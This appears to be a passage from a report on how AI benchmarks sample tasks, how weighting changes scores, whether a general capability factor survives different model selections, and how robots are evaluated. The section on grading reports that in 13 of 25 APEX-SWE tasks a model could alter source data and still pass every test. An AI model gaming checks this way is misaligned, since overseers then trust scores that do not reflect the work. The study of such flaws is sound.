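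### Tasks within human experience

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet proposes a narrower population: tasks that fit within human experience. He rejects Legg and Hutter's single absolute scale and argues that any measure of intelligence needs a stated scope. He thinks human experience is the only scope researchers can meaningfully approach for now.

Chollet argues that human intelligence is specialised. People are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a computer that always goes to the farthest remaining point. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim well, so a general factor would appear in their results, but even the fittest person couldn't function on the surface of Venus. A general factor in benchmark scores likewise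 describes the range of tasks in the benchmarks and may not extend to very different ones.

Chollet also wants the test to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills, instead of how well it performs a given task. Given unlimited practice data, a program could master any video game by storing a good action for every situation, and it would still be useless at anything else. His measure takes into account the system's built-in knowledge, its practice and how different the new task is from what it has practised. If two systems with the same built-in knowledge reach 80% on a new game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this standard. The tasks must also be new to the system's developers, who could otherwise build in the solutions. For a fair comparison with people, the test should assume only knowledge of the kind people are born with,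 such as a basic sense of objects, numbers, space and other agents' goals.

Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks put this into practice with puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that the benchmarks may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence. This is a sampling problem too, since the puzzles are a small, deliberately chosen part of human experience.

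Learning efficiency is relevant to untested work, especially work that developers haven't trained their models to do. But the bank mostly wants to know whether the model can do the work, and a model that needed ten million examples to learn it may be as useful as one that needed ten.

### Counting workers, hours or pay

For paid work, O*NET provides a list of tasks and labour statistics provide possible weights. Suppose an economy has 600 care workers, 300 clerks and 100 lawyers. A care worker works 20 hours a week and earns $25,000 a year, a clerk works 40 hours and earns $50,000, and a lawyer works 60 hours and earns $200,000. Researchers test two models on a random sample of tasks from each occupation:

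| Occupation | Share of workers | Share of hours | Share of pay | Model A's success | Model B's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 60% | 40% | 30% | 70% | 50% |
| Clerks | 30% | 40% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Lawyers | 10% | 20% | 40% | 30% | 70% |

The overall results depend on the weights:

| Weighted by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 63% | 55% |
| Hours | 58% | 58% |
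| Pay | 51% | 61% |

Model A is ahead when tasks are weighted by workers, but model B is ahead when they are weighted by pay. A union might reasonably weight by workers to learn how a typical member's job could change, while an investor estimating the market for AI labour might reasonably weight by pay. But pay is a poor measure of how much work matters to the people it helps. In this economy, weighting by pay makes an hour of a lawyer's work count nearly three times as much as an hour of care.

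Wang and colleagues also compared agent benchmarks with each occupation's total pay (its number of workers times its median salary). The underrepresented fields include both management, which accounts for a large share of pay, and low-paid personal care. Weighting occupations differently would therefore change the size of the gaps but would not make the benchmarks representative.

Tasks within an occupation need weights too. If a nurse makes 40 one-minute chart checks and spends two hours on a care plan, the checks are 98% of the tasks by count but 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues caution that their importance weights don't show how many workers perform each activity.

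### Tasks people would delegate, and tasks that could cause harm

A company designing an AI assistant may care most about the tasks that people would hand over to it. This population excludes things people want to do themselves, such as reading to their children, even if a model could do them. Unlike the usage logs, it includes tasks that people would hand over only to a better model, such as handling the dispute between sales and production. Researchers could ask people which tasks they would hand over if the model did them as well as they could themselves, although their answers might change after they tried it.

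For safety questions, a task's weight depends on how much harm a mistake could cause. Suppose a hospital sends 1,000 letters, 900 of them routine and 100 that change a patient's dose. Model C gets 90 routine letters and 1 dose letter wrong, and model D gets 45 routine letters and 2 dose letters wrong. D's success rate is higher, at 95.3% against 90.9%. But if a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a routine mistake, C's errors add up to 190 units of harm and D's to 245.

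For deliberate misuse, even a weighted average can mislead. If an attack has five necessary steps and a model always succeeds at four but never at the fifth, its average success rate is 80%, yet it can't carry out the attack alone. It could still be dangerous if used by someone who can do the fifth step.

### Work that occupational lists leave out

Even if O*NET included unpaid work such as a parent's cooking, weighting tasks by pay would give it a weight of zero. This matters for products that people use at home. Most messages on ChatGPT's consumer plans are personal, so a score based on occupational weights is a poor measure of how well the product does most of what people use it for.

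Automation also changes the list itself. Suppose a firm's staff spend 50 hours a week transcribing recordings, where a model succeeds 95% of the time, and 50 hours negotiating, where it succeeds 20% of the time. Weighted by hours, the model's success rate is about 58%. The firm then has the model do the transcription, and staff spend only 5 hours a week on it. Weighted by the new hours, the same model's success rate falls to about 27%, because transcription now makes up only 5 of the staff's 55 hours.

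Statisticians who measure inflation have a similar problem, since a basket of goods from 1990 contains no smartphones. They can keep the old basket or update it. For AI, weighting tasks by the old mix of work measures how much of the work people used to do the model can handle, while updating the weights measures how much of the remaining work it can handle.

The 5 hours are also spent on a new kind of task, because correcting a transcript requires different skills from typing one. Cheap transcription may also create work that nobody paid for before, such as searching the records of every meeting for broken promises. A survey of workers can't include such tasks until somebody is doing them.

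### What counts as one task

The number of tasks in a job depends on how someone divides it. Suppose a job is an hour of writing a letter and an hour of phone calls. A model succeeds at 10% of the calls. The letter has four 15-minute steps, and the model has an independent 90% chance of getting each right, so it gets the whole letter right 66% of the time.

| How the job is divided | Average success |
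|---|---|
| Two tasks, the letter and the call | 38% |
| Five tasks, each with equal weight | 74% |
| Five tasks, weighted by time | 50% |

Weighting by time stops the letter from gaining influence just because someone has split it into steps. Some difference remains, because each step is easier to get right than the whole letter. Anyone comparing benchmarks therefore has to check whether they use whole tasks or fragments.

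Two tasks can also look the same but belong to different work. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) give the example of compiling a table of numbers from a set of reports, which could be the last step of an analysis or a check during an audit. They draw on the sociologist Andrew Abbott, who argued that problems move between occupations and that each occupation has its own standards for a good solution. They propose describing benchmarks by work activities, which are larger than single tasks but smaller than occupations. They grouped O*NET's task statements into 18 such activities, whereas O*NET has 41 general activities. Neither number is uniquely correct, and weighting each category equally would give different results under the two schemes.

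Grading can narrow a task further. Hua and colleagues examined 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, and found that in 13 of them a model could alter the source data and still pass every test. One task was to upload a list of users. The tests checked that the program ran and put a non-empty file in the right place, but not that the file contained the right users, so a model's score on that task is evidence only about producing a file.

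### Whether a population of all tasks exists

Raji and colleagues doubt that any dataset can represent general ability, and the difficulty of counting tasks supports their doubt. A list of "all tasks" would require a rule for dividing work into tasks and a set of weights for them. Neither the mathematical nor the occupational approach provides a rule or weights that everyone has reason to accept.

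One reply is that each decision determines its own population of tasks, so nobody needs a population of all tasks. The hospital cares about its letters, the bank about its employees' work and the investor about total pay. This is convincing for decisions like these, and selection bias is then a definite quantity in each case. The reply doesn't work for a developer who publishes one score as a measure of general ability for millions of users, because their decisions involve many different populations.

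The choice of population sometimes affects models' scores more than their rankings. If one model is better than another at every type of task, it ranks higher however those types are weighted. Models A and B change places only because A is better at care work and B at legal work. A model's score depends on the population even when its rank doesn't, and model A's score could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

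Decisions about the future are harder, because the population of tasks they concern doesn't exist yet. A government planning job training for 2035 needs to know what work people will do then, which depends partly on what AI can do and what employers choose to delegate to it. The government can list several possible mixes of work and calculate a model's average score under each, but it can't draw a sample from any of them today.

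## Whether benchmark correlations would survive a different selection

If models had a general capability, someone could use it to rank them on untested work without first agreeing on a population of tasks. The main evidence for such a capability is that benchmark scores correlate strongly, at 0.73 on average in Ilić and Gignac's study. But researchers measured these correlations on the models and benchmarks they had available. A different selection of either could make the correlations stronger, weaker or even negative.

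### Models that are close together

Taller adults tend to weigh more, but among adults who are all between 175 and 177 centimetres tall, height is almost useless for predicting weight. There is too little variation in height for the link to show. Statisticians call this *range restriction*, and it affects benchmark correlations when a study includes only models of similar capability. A standard formula converts a correlation from a narrow group to a wider one:

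r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1)),

where r is the correlation in the narrow group, r′ is the correlation in the wide group, and u is the spread of scores on one of the benchmarks in the wide group divided by its spread in the narrow group. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.40 among leading models, and scores on one of them vary twice as much among all models, the correlation among all models is 0.66.

The formula also works in the other direction, so halving the spread would reduce Ilić and Gignac's correlation from 0.73 to 0.47. If scores follow a bell curve, two randomly chosen models keep their order from one benchmark to another about 76% of the time with a correlation of 0.73 and 66% with 0.47. The higher correlation is more relevant to someone deciding whether to replace a very old model, and the lower to a company choosing among this month's leading models.

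The formula assumes a linear relation between the benchmarks, with equal scatter along the line. This assumption fails when the leading models score nearly perfectly on one of them. The formula also requires a group of models with scores on both benchmarks, so it can't estimate a benchmark's correlation with work on which models haven't been tested.

### Models from different years

Suppose developers improve programming and medical knowledge every year through separate efforts. Among models released in the same year, the two skills are unrelated. A researcher who pools models from many years will still find a correlation, because newer models are better at both. If the shared trend has four times the variance of each skill's own part, the correlation is

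variance of trend / (variance of trend + variance of own part) = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80.

This correlation would not help predict a third skill that developers have neglected. That skill has no trend, so it would be uncorrelated with the other two even in the pooled data.

Subtracting the trend from each benchmark would reduce the correlation between programming and medicine to zero, which is correct in this example. But if a single ability drove both skills and grew every year, the same subtraction would remove part of that ability. A drop in the correlation after adjusting for release date therefore doesn't prove that the general factor isn't real.

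Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, made this adjustment for 19 models with complete scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. The largest component accounted for 90% of the variation before the adjustment and 77% after it. All ten correlations stayed positive, and their average fell from 0.82 to 0.71. So steady improvement over time explains only a small part of the agreement between these tests.

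Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On the same five tests, the largest component accounted for 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven models from the following six months. For the period after that, he reports 64%, based on only four models and four of the tests. This last figure is nearly worthless as evidence, because when he shuffled the scores of seven models to make them unrelated, the share reached 64% about 5% of the time, and with four models it would do so more often. No second factor passed his significance test in any group of models large enough to test.

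Range restriction, which lowers correlations when scores are closer together, could explain the earlier fall. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the first two of these periods, which left the models less room to differ. The average correlation on the four tests fell from 0.90 to 0.73. The range restriction formula gives almost the same drop, to 0.72, if the spread of scores halves.

### Benchmarks that separate the models

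The choice of benchmarks can create a general factor. Suppose models have two unrelated abilities, A and B, and differ three times as much in A as in B. Designers write five tests of each, and every test adds a random error as large as the typical difference in B. Across the ten tests, the largest component accounts for 46% of the variation and the next for 30%. The designers then notice that the tests of B barely separate the models, so they replace them with five more tests of A. The largest component now accounts for 91% of the variation, although the models haven't changed.

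Hudson's formula for weighting a bank's benchmarks could have a similar effect, since it rewards a wide spread among the leading models.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, measure how many dimensions a set of scores has with the formula

effective dimensionality = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one component. The result is 1 if a single component accounts for everything, and k if k components share the variance equally. In the example, it falls from 3.2 to 1.2 when the designers replace the tests of B.

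Sha and Zhao measured the effective dimensionality of different selections of 100 tasks from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, using results from 153 models. It was about 19 for tasks that used seven software libraries and about 18 for tasks from a single library, so varying the topic made almost no difference. It fell to about 10 when they picked the tasks with the most similar patterns of success and failure across models. These values are too high in absolute terms because each result is only a pass or a fail, but comparing them is still useful.

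Selection can also weaken a general factor. Sha and Zhao advise adding a benchmark to a collection only if its highest correlation with the existing ones is below 0.7. This is a sensible way to avoid redundant tests, but it would also shrink the collection's general factor, so weak correlations in that collection would not be evidence that models lack a general capability.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, has six benchmarks but an effective dimensionality of 1.7 across 4,576 models. Sha and Zhao recalculated this figure for seven groups of these models and got values between 1.5 and 2.2. When they instead grouped the models by overall score, the value was 1.4 among fairly strong models and 2.5 among the strongest. They suggest that developers train the strongest models in more varied ways.

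The leaderboard's overall ranking changes only moderately with fewer benchmarks. If the leaderboard used only the three benchmarks that Sha and Zhao chose for their independence, about 92% of pairs of models would keep their order. But only five of the top ten models would stay in the top ten, so the choice of benchmarks matters most to someone looking for the best model.

### Models chosen for their strengths

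Suppose mathematics and writing are unrelated abilities. Of 400 models, 100 are strong at both, 100 only at mathematics, 100 only at writing, and 100 at neither. Hardly anyone uses the last group, so a study leaves it out. Among the remaining 300, half of those strong at mathematics are also strong at writing, compared with all of those weak at mathematics. The correlation in the study is −0.50, although the abilities are unrelated across all 400 models.

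Sha and Zhao found a reversal of this kind. Across the 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, correlate at about 0.5 with scores on MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. In a subset of 188 models with public results for each part of the benchmarks, the correlation is −0.64. The subset contains a larger share of well-known models, so selecting for stronger models is a plausible cause, but they didn't test this.

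They attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes in the two groups. However, when they control for size, the correlation is still −0.63 in the subset and 0.32 among all the models, so size can't be the whole explanation.

The reversal also affects how useful an overall score can be. Sha and Zhao prove that if two benchmarks correlate at r, no weighted average of them (with positive weights) can correlate with both at more than

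√((1 + r)/2).

This limit is 0.87 when r is 0.5 and 0.42 when r is −0.64. So an average that predicts both skills well across all the models predicts at least one of them poorly in the subset.

Some pairs of benchmarks are less sensitive to the choice of models. BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, correlates at 0.96 with MMLU-Pro, an exam on academic subjects, both in the subset and across all the models.

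### Model size and the general factor

Larger models tend to do better on most tests, so size could produce correlations much as a time trend does. Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size. He analysed the scores of 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 types of task from BIG-Bench Hard. The largest factor explained 72% of the variance shared by the tasks, and size explained 47% of the variation in the models' scores on this factor. After he adjusted for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and a few pairs became slightly negative.

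In these results, size explains less than half of the variation in the general factor. Kearns also fitted a model in which size influences several separate abilities, and for this model he converted the scores to a different scale. The dominant factor disappeared, and the two largest factors held 41% and 36% of the shared variance. The change of scale removed the dominant factor, and adding size made little further difference, since the two largest factors held 41% and 37% with the new scale and no information about size.

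His prediction test also counts against the idea that the factor is mostly size. Kearns hid each type of task in turn and predicted the best models' scores on it from the weaker models' scores and an estimate of ability:

| Ability estimated from | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Size alone | 3.56 |
| Main components of the other 18 scores (Ruan and colleagues' method) | 1.47 |
| Kearns's model, with the other 18 scores and size | 1.16 |

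Scores on other tasks predict much better than size does, so they must contain information that size doesn't. The difference between the last two methods isn't statistically significant, and a single type of task accounts for about 70% of it.

### Adjusting for release date on a 2026 leaderboard

Companies rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) adjusts for release date instead. The data come from Artificial Analysis's leaderboard on 6 July 2026 and cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Zhu classes four benchmarks as economic because they imitate professional or practical work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (a set of command-line tasks), and τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking (two tests in which an agent deals with a simulated customer). The main findings are based on only the 96 configurations that had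 results on all twelve benchmarks.

Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. Zhu extracted three factors to see how dominant the general factor was. The largest explained 74.5% of the shared variance, and release date explained about half of the variation in the models' scores on it. After adjustment for release date, the largest factor's share fell to 59.6%.

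This drop of 14.9 percentage points fell just short of the 15-point threshold Zhu had set in advance. Zhu reports the hypothesis as not met, but the margin is meaningless because the 95% interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, which is compatible with no effect of release date and with a very large one. The figures also depend on what counts as a model. With one configuration for each underlying model, the largest factor's share starts at 90.2% and falls by 24.1 points.

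Setting thresholds in advance prevents a researcher from changing them to suit the results. File records date Zhu's plan to 59 minutes before the leaderboard data was captured, but Zhu deposited the plan afterwards, so the evidence that the thresholds came first is weaker than a public registration would be.

### Two tests with opposite answers

Zhu then tested whether the economic benchmarks measure something the other benchmarks don't, with one test of structure and one of prediction. The structural test counts a factor only if it is larger than random data would produce. By this rule, the benchmarks had a single factor both before and after the date adjustment, so there was no separate economic factor.

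If the analysis is forced to use three factors, all four economic benchmarks are tied most closely to the same one, but that factor doesn't clearly represent economic work. A harder set of command-line tasks and a test of broad knowledge are also tied most closely to it, though Zhu classes neither as economic. Both are tied to it more closely than the two customer tests are.

Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. Using the three factors instead of the average reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), with scores scaled to a variance of 1. The improvement was clear for three of the four economic benchmarks and uncertain for τ²-Bench.

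So the structural test finds one dimension, while the predictive test favours several. Both results can be right, because a factor has to account for much more variation to pass the structural test than to improve predictions slightly. The improvement averaged 0.048 on the other eight benchmarks, slightly more than on the economic ones, so it isn't specific to economic work.

The predictive result also depends on the statistical method. Using three factors improved the predictions of two linear methods but raised the squared error of two methods based on decision trees by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu reasonably gives more weight to the linear methods because they were more accurate, but the evidence for several dimensions is still less secure than the narrow interval suggests.

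Zhu never held out the four economic benchmarks together, which is the most important limitation for someone interested in untested kinds of work. The predictions for GDPval could use scores on the command-line tasks and both customer tests. A company that has only exam scores is in a weaker position because it has no data on work similar to what it wants to predict. Zhu acknowledges that withholding the whole group would be a sharper test. The predictions might hold up fairly well, since the economic benchmarks correlate with the academic ones almost as strongly as with one another, but nobody can tell without running the test.

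Like Epoch's capability formula, the method needed some models' results on the hidden benchmark, so it can't predict scores for a kind of work with no results.

On the Open LLM Leaderboard, Sha and Zhao found that IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, had the weakest correlations with the other benchmarks. In Zhu's leaderboard data, a similar test called IFBench is one of two benchmarks outside the main cluster. Adding a different kind of task can therefore weaken the general factor even when all the tasks involve only text, and including tasks that involve managing people might weaken it further.

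### A "deep" world and a "contingent" world

In the Epoch AI post about general capability, Burnham describes two possible reasons why benchmark scores correlate. In a "deep" world, a single ability governs success at very different tasks, so a developer who improves that ability improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, developers must improve many abilities separately. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of those abilities.

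The example of programming and medical knowledge describes a contingent world with only two abilities. Current benchmark scores would look much the same in a deep world. But in a deep world, unlike a contingent one, models would also get better at tasks that no developer has tried to improve them on.

Burnham finds examples of both in the history of AI. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models were trained only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, but they beat specialised systems at many language tasks.

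Burnham's new evidence is a second component in the scores. In Epoch AI's data, the largest component accounted for about half of the variation, and only one other reached even borderline statistical significance. Models score high on this second component if they are better at operating computers and doing office tasks than their general level suggests, and worse at video understanding, visual puzzles and very hard mathematics. Burnham calls it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

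He considers it a bit of evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on making Claude good at programming as an agent, and this did not make Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics. But the pattern also fits a world with one strong general ability and some weaker specialised ones. Epoch AI also filled gaps in the data using the scores of similar models, which could have exaggerated or blurred the differences between companies. The five Claude models date from 2024 and 2025, so later ones may have a different profile.

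Burnham thinks how developers spend money may be stronger evidence. They invest heavily in training data for particular industries, which would be unnecessary if a single ability improved everything. But he points out that training on this data might still transfer well to other tasks.

Experiments give more direct evidence than correlations because researchers choose what each model is trained on. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training a small model on mathematics improved its programming but not its answers to hard science questions. Training one skill can therefore improve another, but doesn't always. At least for small models and written tasks, benchmark correlations seem to come partly from shared abilities and partly from what developers choose to train.

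### Testing something unusual

Burnham suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual, with questions that haven't leaked into training data, and checking whether its scores correlate with general capability. He sees two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what models have trained on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. He also suspects that benchmarks attract more attention when the leading models do badly on them, which would make the well-known unusual benchmarks a biased selection.

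The choice of models also affects the correlation. A shared trend over time could produce a high correlation among models from different years, while the narrow range of scores among leading models from the same month could hide a real one. Using large and small models from the same few months would avoid both problems, although part of any correlation would then reflect size. The study would also need many models. If ten models give a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.89, whereas with 50 models it runs from 0.39 to 0.75.

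A few results from 2026 come close to this test. In Haznitrama and colleagues' study, scores on visual pattern puzzles barely correlated with scores on standard benchmarks, but the study had at most ten models. Models have also improved at Epoch's secret game puzzles. In a deep world, models would improve even at tasks that developers had neglected, but developers may have trained them on similar puzzles. Zhu also describes a study in which Wan and colleagues used occupation-specific benchmarks to predict GDPval scores. In most comparisons, these predicted the scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, which suggests that similarity to the target work matters, though this study also had only ten models.

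Zhu has published the data and code, so anyone could run a larger test by hiding the scores on all four economic benchmarks and predicting them from the other eight benchmarks for the same 96 configurations. That would measure how well mostly academic scores predict performance on practical computer tasks, but it would provide no evidence about work that can't be done on a computer.

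## Physical, hands-on and tacit-skill tasks

Benchmarks cover very little of the work people do away from a computer. Hudson found no public language-model benchmark for activities such as operating vehicles, and only two of the 43 agent benchmarks that Wang and colleagues examined are about physical work. Predicting how well AI would do a plumber's job from its scores on written questions is therefore an extreme extrapolation.

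An *embodied task*, such as loading a dishwasher, requires a system to sense and move things in the physical world. *Tacit skill* is know-how that its holder can't fully put into words, such as a plumber's feel for how far to tighten a joint before it cracks. Many jobs need both, but a robot that moves identical boxes needs little tacit skill, while a manager settling a dispute between sales and production may need a lot of it and do no physical work.

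### Why human difficulty can mislead

In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play draughts as well as an adult, but very hard to give it a one-year-old's ability to see and move. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless to people because they evolved in animals over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning feels hard because it is recent. If he was right, how hard people find a task is a poor guide to how hard it is to automate.

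Researchers often extend results to new tasks based on how hard those tasks are for people. METR's time horizon, for example, is based on how long people take. That may work well within programming, but turning a key in a lock takes a person only a few seconds and is still hard for a robot.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. Someone can recognise a friend's face in a crowd without being able to explain how. A written benchmark therefore tests the part of a skill that experts can put into words, and a model that learns only from text has a similar limit. Polanyi's argument doesn't rule out machines learning tacit skills in other ways. An apprentice picks them up by watching and practising, and a robot could in principle learn them from recordings of people's movements.

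### What a physical test costs

A programming benchmark can run a thousand attempts overnight. Testing a real robot is slower because somebody has to put every object back after each attempt and stand by in case the arm hits something. It is also hard to write a program that checks whether a towel is folded well enough, so a person often has to judge the result. If each attempt took five minutes, including the reset, 4,000 attempts would take more than 300 hours.

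A robotics researcher's newsletter, *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, describes how these costs shaped a competition at Meta. Robots had to find a named object in a home and move it somewhere else. About 60 teams submitted software for the simulated homes, but the organisers tested only three entries in the real apartment Meta had built. The author now thinks even the $25,000 robot was probably too expensive.

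Tests at different sites are also hard to compare. Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *RoboArena* that lighting, camera angles and small manufacturing differences between robots can change the conditions. Researchers have usually responded by testing a handful of tasks in one or two standard scenes, which makes the sample of tasks even narrower.

### Simulated chores and real robot arms

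BEHAVIOR-1K avoids most of these problems by simulating household chores. Resetting a simulated kitchen takes one command, nothing breaks, and a program can check where every object ended up. The benchmark chose its chores after surveying people about what they would like robots to do, so the list resembles the population of tasks people would delegate. Wang and colleagues matched 50 of the benchmark's tasks to nine of the 23 job families. Household chores evidently overlap with many kinds of paid work but are not a good sample of any of them.

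Atreya and colleagues note that results from simulators, which copy the real world imperfectly, sometimes don't match how well a *policy*, the program that controls a robot, works in reality. Their system, RoboArena, therefore uses real robots at seven universities. Each university has the same model of robot arm on a movable table.

An evaluator gets two unidentified policies from a central server, arranges some objects, and writes an instruction. The evaluator runs both policies from closely matched starting conditions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, and chooses the better one. Only the two runs in a pair have to match, so other universities don't need to reproduce the scene. For safety, every new policy first runs in a test environment with a trained evaluator who can stop the robot.

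RoboArena ranks the policies with a formula that allows for differences between tasks:

chance that A beats B = sum over task groups of (group's share) × (A's chance of success) × (B's chance of failure).

Suppose policy A succeeds at 73% of the easier tasks and policy B at 50%. A then succeeds where B fails in 0.73 × 0.50, or 37%, of comparisons. On harder tasks, if their success rates are 5% and 2%, this happens in only 5% of comparisons, so most of those comparisons provide little information about which policy is better. The method estimates the task groups from the evaluators' preferences alone.

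For RoboArena, Atreya and colleagues collected 612 pairwise comparisons of seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they had evaluators run the other five policies on every task too, making 4,284 runs in all. RoboArena's ranking was closer to the ranking from all these runs than that of a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. This supports testing many varied tasks instead of standardising a few. But the comparison favours RoboArena, because its own 1,224 runs are among the 4,284 and the rest used the same tasks.

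RoboArena is still a convenience sample, because evaluators choose the tasks and are limited to what one robot arm on a table can attempt. The newsletter, as of June 2026, describes the tasks as largely picking things up and putting them down. It also reports that some teams often failed to complete the comparisons they had volunteered for, and that the leaderboard now marks policies with few results. A policy called Spirit was competing for first place, but confidence in its ranking was low.

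*RobotArena ∞* (Jangir, 2026) moves the comparisons into simulation, so people only have to say which attempt was better. It also varies textures and object positions to test whether a policy still works.

Scores on another simulated benchmark, RoboLab, have risen very quickly. Its maker, NVIDIA, listed these success rates in November 2026:

| Policy | All 120 tasks | Complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
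| AMP1 | 86.0% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% | 50.6% |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Policy | 36.8% | 25.3% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 13.5% |
| π0 | 5.0% | 0.0% |

Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, an NVIDIA model, had been first in June. NVIDIA reports that RoboLab's rankings correlate strongly with RoboArena's, which suggests that simulation can show which policies are better on real tabletop tasks. But a correlation between rankings can't show how often AMP1 would succeed on a real table, let alone in an unfamiliar kitchen.

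### Time horizons outside software

METR compared time horizons across several domains in 2025. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that domains other than software showed similar exponential trends, but at different levels. METR expects the horizons for all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude.

If two domains have the same doubling time, the difference in level amounts to a delay:

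delay = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the two horizons).

If horizons double every six months, a domain whose horizon is a hundredth as long is about 3.3 years behind. Calculating this delay requires at least one measurement in that domain. It also assumes that both horizons keep growing at the same rate, which similar past trends support only moderately, especially in a physical domain with few measurements.

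AI performance varies widely even among tasks that people do on a computer. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives the example of OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, while the best AI systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Yet AI could already find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

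The length of a physical task is also hard to determine. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), an Epoch AI survey of robot abilities, describes a DYNA Robotics robot that folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help. It worked at roughly 60% of human speed, so each napkin would take a person about a minute. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, the robot did a one-minute task more than 850 times, so its day of continuous work is not evidence of a 24-hour time horizon.

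METR's updates since then, through May 2026, have added newer models, but the tasks are still mostly software work. For more recent evidence about physical work, forecasters have to use success rates on particular tasks.

### How well robots worked in early 2026

Rivière and Denain assessed 14 tasks, using company demonstrations, research papers, commercial deployments and interviews. The success rates vary widely:

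| Task | Reported success | Evidence that it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Picking and moving goods in warehouses | Over 99% | Many kinds of object, but in a controlled setting |
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 95% | A related model folded 50 new items in a new home |
| Lacing a shoe | 83% | None |
| A set of difficult manual tasks, including turning a key | About 52% on average | None for other locks |

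These figures aren't a random sample of physical work either. Companies decide what to film and publish, and many demonstrations show a robot trained for one task in one setting. A robot that can use only the lock it practised on has little practical value, and Rivière and Denain advise against assuming that a skill transfers unless someone has shown that it does.

Robots are further ahead at moving around than at handling objects. Commercial robots already deliver food, carry goods through warehouses and inspect underwater pipes. Rivière and Denain explain that a robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, while one reaching for a glass can't. Moravec's evolutionary explanation doesn't predict this difference, since animals moved around long before they used tools. How much error a task tolerates seems to predict robots' progress here better than how old the human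 skill is.

### Whether progress in language models transfers to robots

One argument that general capability will carry over to physical tasks is based on how developers now build robots. They take a model trained on images and text and train it further to produce movements, which makes it a *vision-language-action model*. They hope the earlier training already covers what a laundry basket is and what "put the clothes away" means, so that the model only has to learn how to move the arm.

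According to Rivière and Denain, every leading company working on the hardest household and industrial tasks now starts from a broadly trained model. The Toyota Research Institute compared one such model with models it had trained for single tasks, across 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated attempts. After some further training on the tasks, the general model matched or beat the single-task models on nearly all of them.

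There is also evidence that robots' skills transfer to new places. The company Physical Intelligence trained its π0.5 model on data from around 104 homes. In homes it had never seen, the model tidied bedrooms nearly as well as a version trained on those homes, though it often needed more than one try. Some commentators expect fast progress. Rintamaki, in *The One Nine Thesis*, thinks robots could handle objects at human speed and with 90% reliability by the end of 2026. He concedes that they were not close to this when he wrote and that tests of such claims were still primitive.

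However, broad training can include data other than language. Rivière and Denain's examples include a model that learned from video, another from simulation, and a third from records of real robots. The Toyota result shows that broad training helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from text. The best systems for hard tasks also need training on the task itself. DeepMind's robot needed 2,000 demonstrations to lace a shoe 70% of the time in an easy version of the task.

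The top two entries on RoboLab may be better evidence for the role of language. NVIDIA labels both as "Agentic LM", which suggests a language model directs the robot. But the leaderboard doesn't give either model's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the lead comes from the language model and how much from the tools around it. AMP1 also seems to receive depth measurements, which π0.5 doesn't. Depth alone can't explain the gap, because three other entries with the same kind of input scored between 28% and 42%.

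No one could have predicted these robot results from the models' text scores alone. Three older RoboLab entries were built on the same vision-language model, PaliGemma, and have about 3 billion parameters each, yet their success rates are 3.4%, 5.0% and 15.5%. PaliGemma's text scores can't explain this fourfold difference, which must come from how developers trained the three models to move. Text ability might still matter when the underlying models differ a lot. Researchers could test this by giving several language models the same robot training and comparing their text scores with their success on the robot.

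### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A model without a body can still affect physical work by advising the person who does it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and worked alone on five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence.

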